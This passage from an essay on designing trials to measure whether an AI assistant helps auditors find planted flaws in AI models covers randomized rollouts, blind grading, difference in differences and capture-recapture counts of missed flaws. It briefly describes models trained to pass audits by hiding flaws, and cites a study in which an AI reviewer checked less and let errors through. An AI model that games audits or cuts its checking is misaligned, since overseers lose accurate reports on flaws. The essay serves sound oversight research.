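Teams can also compete for the same experts. Suppose two audit teams each send ten findings a month to a central group of experts, who can investigate 20 a month. One team gets an AI tool and triples its output to 30 equally good findings. If the experts divide their time in proportion, they investigate 15 findings from that team and five from the other. Comparing the two teams' completed investigations would make it look as if AI had tripled the first team's results (15 against five), but the total is still 20. This is the same mistake as comparing job seekers within one French town. Once both teams have the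 tool, each will again have ten findings investigated a month.

Audited systems change partly because developers fix the flaws that audits find. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, and an AI-assisted audit finds 80% of the 50 obvious ones and 20% of the 50 subtle ones. The audit detects 50% of the flaws overall, and the developer fixes those 50. Ten obvious flaws and 40 subtle ones remain. If each remaining flaw has the same chance of detection as before, the next audit finds eight of each kind, or 16 of 50, and the detection rate falls to 32%. The tool works as well as it did before, and the model is safer. But a company that still assumed a 50% detection rate would underestimate how many flaws were left.

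A developer might also change a model in ways that hide flaws instead of removing them, for instance by training it to score well on the audit. The experiments with planted flaws show that this is possible, but not how often it happens by accident.

### When an old pilot understates the benefit

Most social programmes stay much the same between the pilot and wider use, but AI models improve quickly. METR's first trial found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed programmers down, but by early 2026 METR thought AI was probably speeding them up. A manager who rejected coding agents because of the first trial would have been relying on an outdated result within a year. Staff can also learn to use a tool better, and organisations can change their procedures to suit it.

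Results can also improve without new technology. DellaVigna and Linos consider the government units' 1.4-point effect a likely lower bound on what behavioural science can do, partly because an agency can test several nudges and keep the best. A safety team can also drop the tools that didn't help and improve those that did. It should then test the chosen tool again to allow for the winner's curse.

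Better models can also hide the losses from scaling. Suppose a pilot finds an uplift of 10 points, and a shortage of reviewers would halve any uplift in wider use. By the time everyone has the tool, a new model has doubled its potential uplift to 20 points, so the company measures 10 again. The company may conclude that the uplift didn't shrink at scale, when hiring more reviewers could add another 10 points.

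Progress in AI also affects audits, because a developer's next model may be both a better auditor and harder to audit. Suppose people find 40% of the flaws in this year's model without AI and 60% with it. The flaws in next year's model are better hidden, and the figures fall to 20% and 50%. Uplift has risen from 20 points to 30, so this year's pilot understates how much AI will help. But the AI-assisted audit now misses half of the flaws, up from 40%.

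## How to design a measurement that can be trusted

Suppose a company has 40 auditors in eight teams, and an AI assistant that reads transcripts, suggests tests and drafts findings. The company wants to know whether its audits would improve if everyone had the assistant. Studies done elsewhere can't answer this, because the effect depends on the company's own auditors, the models they audit and the tools they already use. The company could run its own study, which would take about ten months and reliably detect only a fairly large effect.

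### The decision and the estimand

The company can make the assistant standard for every audit, leave it optional or withdraw it. Since the choice is about what to offer staff, the estimand is the effect of the offer:

the change in the share of serious planted flaws that auditors name in their final reports when the company offers them the assistant, compared with the tools they use now, in one-day audits over ten months

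If the auditors already use a general chatbot, they keep it in both conditions. Taking it away from the comparison teams would make the assistant look better, but going back to no AI isn't one of the company's options.

The company also decides in advance how large a gain would justify the assistant's cost. In this example it is five percentage points.

### Sixty models and a hidden answer key

An outside group builds 60 test models and keeps the answer key. Nobody at the company, including the people who built the assistant, sees the key until the trial ends. Ten models have no planted flaws and the others have up to six each, for an average of three across all 60.

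The flaws need to be of several kinds, because a tool may help with some and not others. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) describes an AI assessor that checked the assumptions behind studies of climate policy. It caught 86–91% of flaws where the study's evidence was unsound, but only 45% where the evidence was missing. In a model audit, the equivalents might be a model that gives dangerous advice and one that leaves out a necessary warning. The outside group should also vary what triggers the flaws and how it plants them. It should include some natural flaws already found in older models, since planted ones may be easier to find.

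Answer keys can be wrong too. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports an error in the key to its own first benchmark, and notes that planting defects doesn't guarantee a complete list of the defects present. The later version of the benchmark accepted a test case only if its violations exactly matched the key. Nobody can check a language model's behaviour that completely, but the outside group can at least confirm that each planted behaviour appears and look for side effects of the planting. It could also run AI agents through the whole test before any auditor takes it. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended this as a cheap way to find broken tasks.

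### Eight teams in random order

The company draws lots to decide which teams get the assistant first.

| Months | Teams with the assistant | Teams still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 8 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5–6 | 4 | 4 |
| 7–8 | 6 | 2 |
| 9–10 | 8 | 0 |

In each two-month period, every auditor does test audits of four models, chosen at random from 12 that nobody at the company has seen before. Teams with and without the assistant are therefore tested on the same set of models at the same time. Using new models each period limits the damage if auditors talk about what they found.

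This adds up to 800 audits, 20 per person. In the earlier example of a trial with 40 auditors and 20 audits each, the company could reliably detect only a rise from 40% to about 61%. Here each team also serves as its own comparison, and most models contain several flaws, so the company could detect a change of about 12 points. The 95% margin of error would be about 8 points either way. (These figures assume that about half of all flaws are found, that teams' average detection rates have a standard deviation of five points, and that results for flaws in the same model have a correlation of 0.2. If teams also have good and bad months, the margin will be wider.)

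The company should also run the assistant on all 60 models without a person, to find out whether the auditors improve on its results. Repeating the runs on each model may add little. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, three on each of 24 flawed models. The three runs on a model always gave the same result, so the 72 runs gave no more information than 24 independent ones, and the 95% interval for the detection rate ran from 80% to 99%. Narrowing it would have required more models rather than more runs on the same ones.

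### Grading without knowing the group

Auditors submit their findings on a standard form, where each entry contains one claim, the evidence for it and a rank. The form removes much of the polished prose that might reveal the use of the assistant. An administrator then removes names and dates, mixes the entries and sends them to two graders outside the company. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) used a similar procedure for reviews of software designs, in which AI judges saw neutral labels and randomly ordered descriptions.

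Before grading begins, the graders practise on sample reports until they agree well enough. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests an agreement score above 0.70, where 1 is perfect. The graders should also guess which reports came from teams with the assistant. If their guesses are much better than chance, they weren't really blind, and the company should say so when it reports the result.

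Some claims won't match any planted flaw, but they may not all be false alarms, because the original model may have had flaws of its own. The outside group investigates a random sample of these claims, say 100. If 20 are real, about 80% of the unmatched claims are false alarms, and the company can estimate precision without investigating every one.

Ranking matters because a company will usually investigate the top findings first. A tool that ranked the real flaw tenth would be much less useful than one that ranked it first, even if both had the same detection rate. In the 69 successful runs of the clinical test, the AI listed a median of four problems and ranked the planted flaw first in 68.

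### Hours and missed flaws

Auditors can save time by checking less, so the company has to measure hours and missed flaws on the same audits. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this on an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs, each containing nine figures. When the reviewer was told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. One AI model's behaviour is weak evidence about people, but measuring only time would have made this change look like an improvement.

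If a tool saves time but misses more flaws, the company can calculate how costly a missed flaw would have to be to cancel the saving. Lijo calls this the break-even defect cost:

break-even cost = time saved per audit / extra missed flaws per audit

If the assistant saves three hours per audit, but auditors miss three more serious flaws in every 100 audits, it saves 3 / 0.03 = 100 hours for each additional missed flaw. The assistant is worth using only if a missed flaw creates less than 100 hours of later work for the company, which seems unlikely for a serious flaw in a released model. The time anyone spends reading the assistant's output and following up its false alarms should be subtracted from the hours saved.

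### Work without AI, and new versions

After a team gets the assistant, its auditors still do one in five test audits without it, chosen at random. The results of these audits show whether the auditors are losing the ability to work unaided. The trial produces about 80 such audits, which at best can detect a loss of 12 points or more. A six-point fall, like the one among Polish colonoscopists, would probably go unnoticed, so the AI-free audits should continue after the trial.

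Auditors who like the assistant have a reason to put less effort into the audits where they can't use it. Paying a bonus for every serious flaw they find, with or without the assistant, would help counter this. Managers shouldn't see individual scores, or auditors may start working to raise their scores rather than auditing as they normally would.

The company should keep one version of the assistant for the whole trial if it can. If it has to switch versions, it should do so for every team on the same day. Paskov and colleagues explain that the comparison then remains fair but measures the effect of access to a changing tool rather than to a single model.

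After a major change of model, the company needs to measure again, including the rate of false alarms. In the climate-policy tests, four AI models caught 89% to 100% of the flaws when unsound evidence was present, but differed substantially in how often they flagged sound studies. A team that checked only detection would have thought the models were almost interchangeable. The repeat can be smaller than the original trial. The company could run the old and new versions on their own on 12 fresh models, then randomly assign auditors to one version or the other, as METR did in its fine-tuning pilot.

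### Results that would stop the rollout

Before the first audit, the company registers its plan with the outside group. In the plan, the company states what it will do after each possible result. It decides this in advance because people who have already started using a tool will find reasons to keep it.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Detection is at least 15 points lower with the assistant after month 4, or at least 10 points lower after month 6 or 8 | Pause the rollout and investigate |
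| At the end, the whole 95% interval for the change is above zero, and hours and false alarms are within agreed limits | Make the assistant standard |
| The interval includes zero | Leave it optional, make no claim that it improves audits, and keep measuring |
| The whole interval is below zero | Withdraw it |

The limit is looser after month 4 because only two teams have the assistant by then, so the estimate is very noisy. Under the earlier assumptions, an assistant with no effect would trigger a pause about one time in 20, and one that lowered detection by 10 points would trigger one more than half the time. The company could choose stricter limits and accept more false alarms, since an unnecessary pause wastes a few weeks while a harmful tool lets flawed models through.

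Fixing these limits in advance also keeps repeated testing from raising the risk of a false positive. If the company tested for a significant difference after months 4, 6, 8 and 10, using the usual 5% threshold each time, there would be about a 13% chance that at least one of these tests found one even if the assistant had no effect.

The trial may well end up in the third row, so that row deserves the most thought. If the assistant truly raises detection by five points, which the company has said is worth having, the interval will include zero almost four times in five. When it does, leaving the assistant optional is reasonable, but the company still won't know whether it helps.

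An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the assistant makes no difference. To claim that it makes none, the company has to state beforehand the largest difference it would ignore, and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* set that margin at 15 percentage points. This may be acceptable for software designs, but a company that ignored a 15-point fall in the detection of dangerous behaviour would be taking a considerable risk.

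### Difference in differences

Sometimes the company can't randomize, perhaps because half the teams adopted the assistant last year, before anyone thought of measuring its effect. If the company has audit results on known flaws from before and after the adoption, it can compare how much the results changed for teams that adopted the assistant and teams that didn't.

| | Before | After | Change |
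|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that adopted the assistant | 50% | 62% | +12 |
| Teams that didn't | 50% | 56% | +6 |

The adopters improved by 12 points and the other teams by 6, perhaps because everyone had gained experience, so the estimated effect is 12 − 6 = 6 points. Comparing the adopters only with their own past would have given 12.

This method, called difference in differences, assumes parallel trends. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) defines this as the gap between the two groups staying constant, on average, if nobody had received the treatment. Suppose instead that the adopters had been improving by two points a year more than the others before they got the assistant. If that had continued, they would have reached 58% without the assistant, and its effect would be 4 points. The same paper describes methods that allow for a gap already growing or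 shrinking steadily, but they need several years of earlier results and assume that the old pattern would have continued.

Analysts usually check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand, which helps, but passing the check isn't proof. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) examines how an online consultation system affected antibiotic prescribing. A test on late adopters found no significant difference in trend in the year before they adopted the system. But when the researchers assumed that the small difference they did see would continue in a straight line, no effect after adoption was statistically significant.

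The 6-point effect could also be due to chance, because the estimate combines the errors in four separate averages. Even with 1,000 independent audits behind each percentage in the table, the margin of error would be slightly more than 6 points.

### Randomized encouragement

If every auditor already has access to the assistant, the company can't create a group without it. It can still randomly choose half of them for an invitation to a short course on using the tool, and compare everyone invited with everyone else. Suppose the invitation raises use from 30% to 70%, and the detection rate is 56% among those invited and 52% among the rest. As in the earlier adjustment for auditors who ignored their assigned group, the effect of using the assistant is

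effect of the offer / change in use = (56 − 52) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 10 points

The estimate will be wrong if the invitation affects detection other than by changing how much people use the assistant. If the course also teaches general auditing skills that add one point to the invited group's detection rate, the assistant accounts for only three of the four points, and its true effect is 3 / 0.40 = 7.5 points. The course should therefore cover only how to operate the assistant. The method also requires that the invitation doesn't lead anyone to use the assistant less, and that attendees don't pass on what they learn to colleagues who weren't invited.

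Even when all this holds, the estimate doesn't cover enthusiasts who would have used the assistant anyway or sceptics who never will. It is also imprecise, because dividing by 0.40 multiplies the margin of error by 2.5. A margin of 4 points on the effect of offering the tool becomes 10 points on the effect of using it. Encouragement works best when the invitation changes whether many people use the assistant.

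### Staggered rollouts

Introducing a tool to teams in stages gives better evidence of its effect than launching it everywhere at once, even if the order isn't random. If every team starts in March and detection improves in March, the cause could be an easier batch of models. If teams start in March, May and July, and each improves when it starts while the others don't, that explanation is much less plausible.

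The order in which teams start using AI matters a great deal, because if the keenest teams go first, their enthusiasm may explain their results. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) shows that when start dates are random, the standard difference-in-differences calculation gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average effect. The company should check how that average is weighted, because the weights may not match the mix of new and experienced users it expects to have.

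Comparing trends can still mislead when the benefit grows with practice. Suppose the assistant raises a team's score by 4 points during the first six months of use and by 10 points during the next six, relative to working without it. Team A starts in January and team B in July. Between the two halves of the year, B gains 4 points from starting to use the assistant, and A gains 6 from getting better at using it. An analyst who uses A as the comparison for B would calculate 4 − 6 = −2 and conclude that the assistant does harm, although it helped both teams.

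*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor, warns that a widely used regression can be biased when effects change over time, and uses a newer method instead. In the eight-team design, the safest approach is to compare teams that have the assistant with only those teams still waiting for it. The study also reports that Cursor increased speed in the short term and code complexity in the long term, which is a reason not to stop measuring too soon.

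### How many flaws did nobody find?

All these methods need a detection rate, but on a real model nobody knows the total number of flaws. Two independent audits can provide a rough estimate of that total, using a method biologists developed for counting animals. They catch some frogs in a pond, mark and release them, then catch another batch. The fewer marked frogs in the second batch, the more frogs there must be in the pond.

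Suppose audit A finds 30 flaws, audit B finds 24, and 18 of them are the same.

| | Found by B | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 18 | 12 |
| Missed by A | 6 | ? |

B found 18 of A's 30 flaws, or 60%. If B was equally likely to find the flaws that A missed, its 24 flaws are 60% of the total:

total = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

The two audits found 36 different flaws between them, so about four remain unseen. For small numbers, El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, recommend a correction by Chapman:

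total = (31 × 25) / 19 − 1 ≈ 39.8

This hardly changes the answer. But even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone could leave anywhere from zero to about nine flaws.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If the model had another 20 flaws that neither audit could find, the table would look the same and the estimate would still be four, but 24 flaws would remain. An AI-assisted audit and an unaided one will probably share fewer blind spots than two audits with the same assistant, so the company should pair an assisted audit with an unaided one.

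Differences in how hard flaws are to find cause a similar error. Take the earlier example of 100 flaws, of which each audit finds 80% of the 50 obvious ones and 20% of the 50 subtle ones. Each audit finds 50 flaws, and on average they share 34, so the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 34 ≈ 74. Together they have found 66, which suggests that about eight remain, when in fact 34 do. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) passes on advice from earlier work on software to estimate each kind separately, which would give the right answer here: 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 obvious flaws and 10 × 10 / 2 = 50 subtle ones. But the estimate for subtle flaws then depends on an overlap of only two, and one more shared flaw would lower it from 50 to 33.

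The auditors may also describe the same flaw differently. If graders fail to recognise three of the 18 matches, the estimated total rises from 40 to 48, and the estimated number of unseen flaws rises from four to nine. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used overlapping logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of them. The estimates could fail when the gaps in the logs were related or the records didn't match exactly, and nothing in the output revealed the failure.

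Tests on documents with known defects suggest that capture-recapture estimates are unreliable with few auditors. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, used inspections by software professionals at NASA. The estimates were usually too low, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. El Emam and Laitenberger were more positive about two inspectors, but they relied on simulations and mainly looked at whether the estimate leads to the right decision about inspecting again, which even a very inaccurate estimate can do.

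A third audit would let the company check for dependence by seeing whether audits A and B tend to find the same flaws among those that audit C finds. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason, and Geer suggests three or more independent tests of the same software. Even three audits can't reveal a blind spot that all of them share, so a company should treat the estimate as a rough minimum, which is most useful when it is high. If two audits barely overlap, the estimate will be high and the model probably isn't ready for release.

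### Cost and delay

The 800 test audits take 800 working days, about a ninth of the time the 40 auditors work in ten months. Grading adds another 100 days if two graders each spend half an hour on every report, and building the 60 test models costs extra. Running half as many audits would raise the smallest change the company could reliably detect from about 12 points to about 16. Several companies could share the cost of building models, but the more people have used a test model, the more likely its flaws are to leak.

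Safety work is urgent, and measuring the assistant's effect takes auditors away from real models and makes some teams wait for a tool that could help them. Teams wait an average of five months longer than if everyone got the assistant on the first day. If each of the eight teams audits two real models a month, they will do 80 audits without the assistant during the wait. Assuming each model has one serious flaw, they will miss about 10 more flaws if the assistant would have raised detection by 12 percentage points, and about 10 fewer if it would have lowered detection by the same amount. Nobody knows before the trial which is true. The trial also adds less delay if the company would have introduced the assistant in stages anyway.

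The lost auditing time is harder to dismiss, especially for a team that already can't keep up with releases. Such a team could skip the full trial and have a second group audit a random tenth of its real models, so that each of these models gets one audit with the assistant and one without. The extra audits catch flaws in models that people will use, so the time isn't wasted even if the measurement is inconclusive.

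The objection is weakest when a company wants to use the assistant as a reason to cut auditors or release models faster. The company is then relying on the assistant to work, so it is reasonable to spend a few months measuring whether it does.

### Secrecy and conflicts of interest

A full report of the trial would show model developers, and perhaps future models trained on it, which flaws auditors tend to miss, and it might also reveal confidential details of the company's models. Paskov and colleagues describe tiered access as a compromise. The company could publish the design, the number of auditors and models, the main result with its margin of error, and whether it followed the registered plan. Regulators and vetted researchers could see the flaws and the individual reports. The company should agree to this before it knows the result. Otherwise, it may cite security as a reason to withhold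 results only when they are unfavorable.

The company also has a financial interest in the answer, particularly if it sells the assistant. The outside group depends on the company for access and perhaps for its next contract. A contract can guarantee the group's fee and, as one of the interviewed experts noted, its right to publish. Paskov and colleagues add that whether researchers can get such terms may depend on how much they rely on the developer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to disclose any support from a company whose product they are testing, including free use of its models. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, so a second group should be able to check the random assignment, the key and a sample of the grades.

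### Choosing among the kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can settle | Main bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Whether people like the tool and why some avoid it | People misjudge their own gains | A few days |
| Activity logs | How much people use it and on what | Missed flaws leave no record | Low once logging exists |
| AI alone on planted flaws | Which tool or version finds more known flaws | Planted flaws may be easier than natural ones | Low per run, but the models are expensive to build |
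| Randomized trial with planted flaws | Whether offering the tool raises these auditors' detection rate | The same, and people may behave differently in a test | About 900 working days here, plus the models |
| Randomized encouragement | The effect on people whose use depends on the offer | The offer may help in other ways | Moderate, but it needs many people |
| Difference in differences | Whether adopters improved more than others | The groups might have diverged anyway | Low if good records exist |
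| Staggered rollout of real work | The effect under ordinary conditions | Growing effects, and an order that isn't random | Moderate, and some teams wait |
| Two independent audits | A rough minimum for the flaws still unseen | Shared blind spots | Twice the auditing time |
| Failures after release | Whether serious flaws still get through | Rare events, and some models get more use than others | Little work, but possibly years of waiting |

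A company with five auditors can't run the full trial, but it could start by testing the assistant alone on a few dozen models, some flawed and some clean, ideally ones that another organisation has built and kept private. If the assistant finds little or raises constant false alarms, the company has avoided an unnecessary trial. If it does well, paired audits of real models are the next step, since they will show whether the assistant and the auditors find different flaws.
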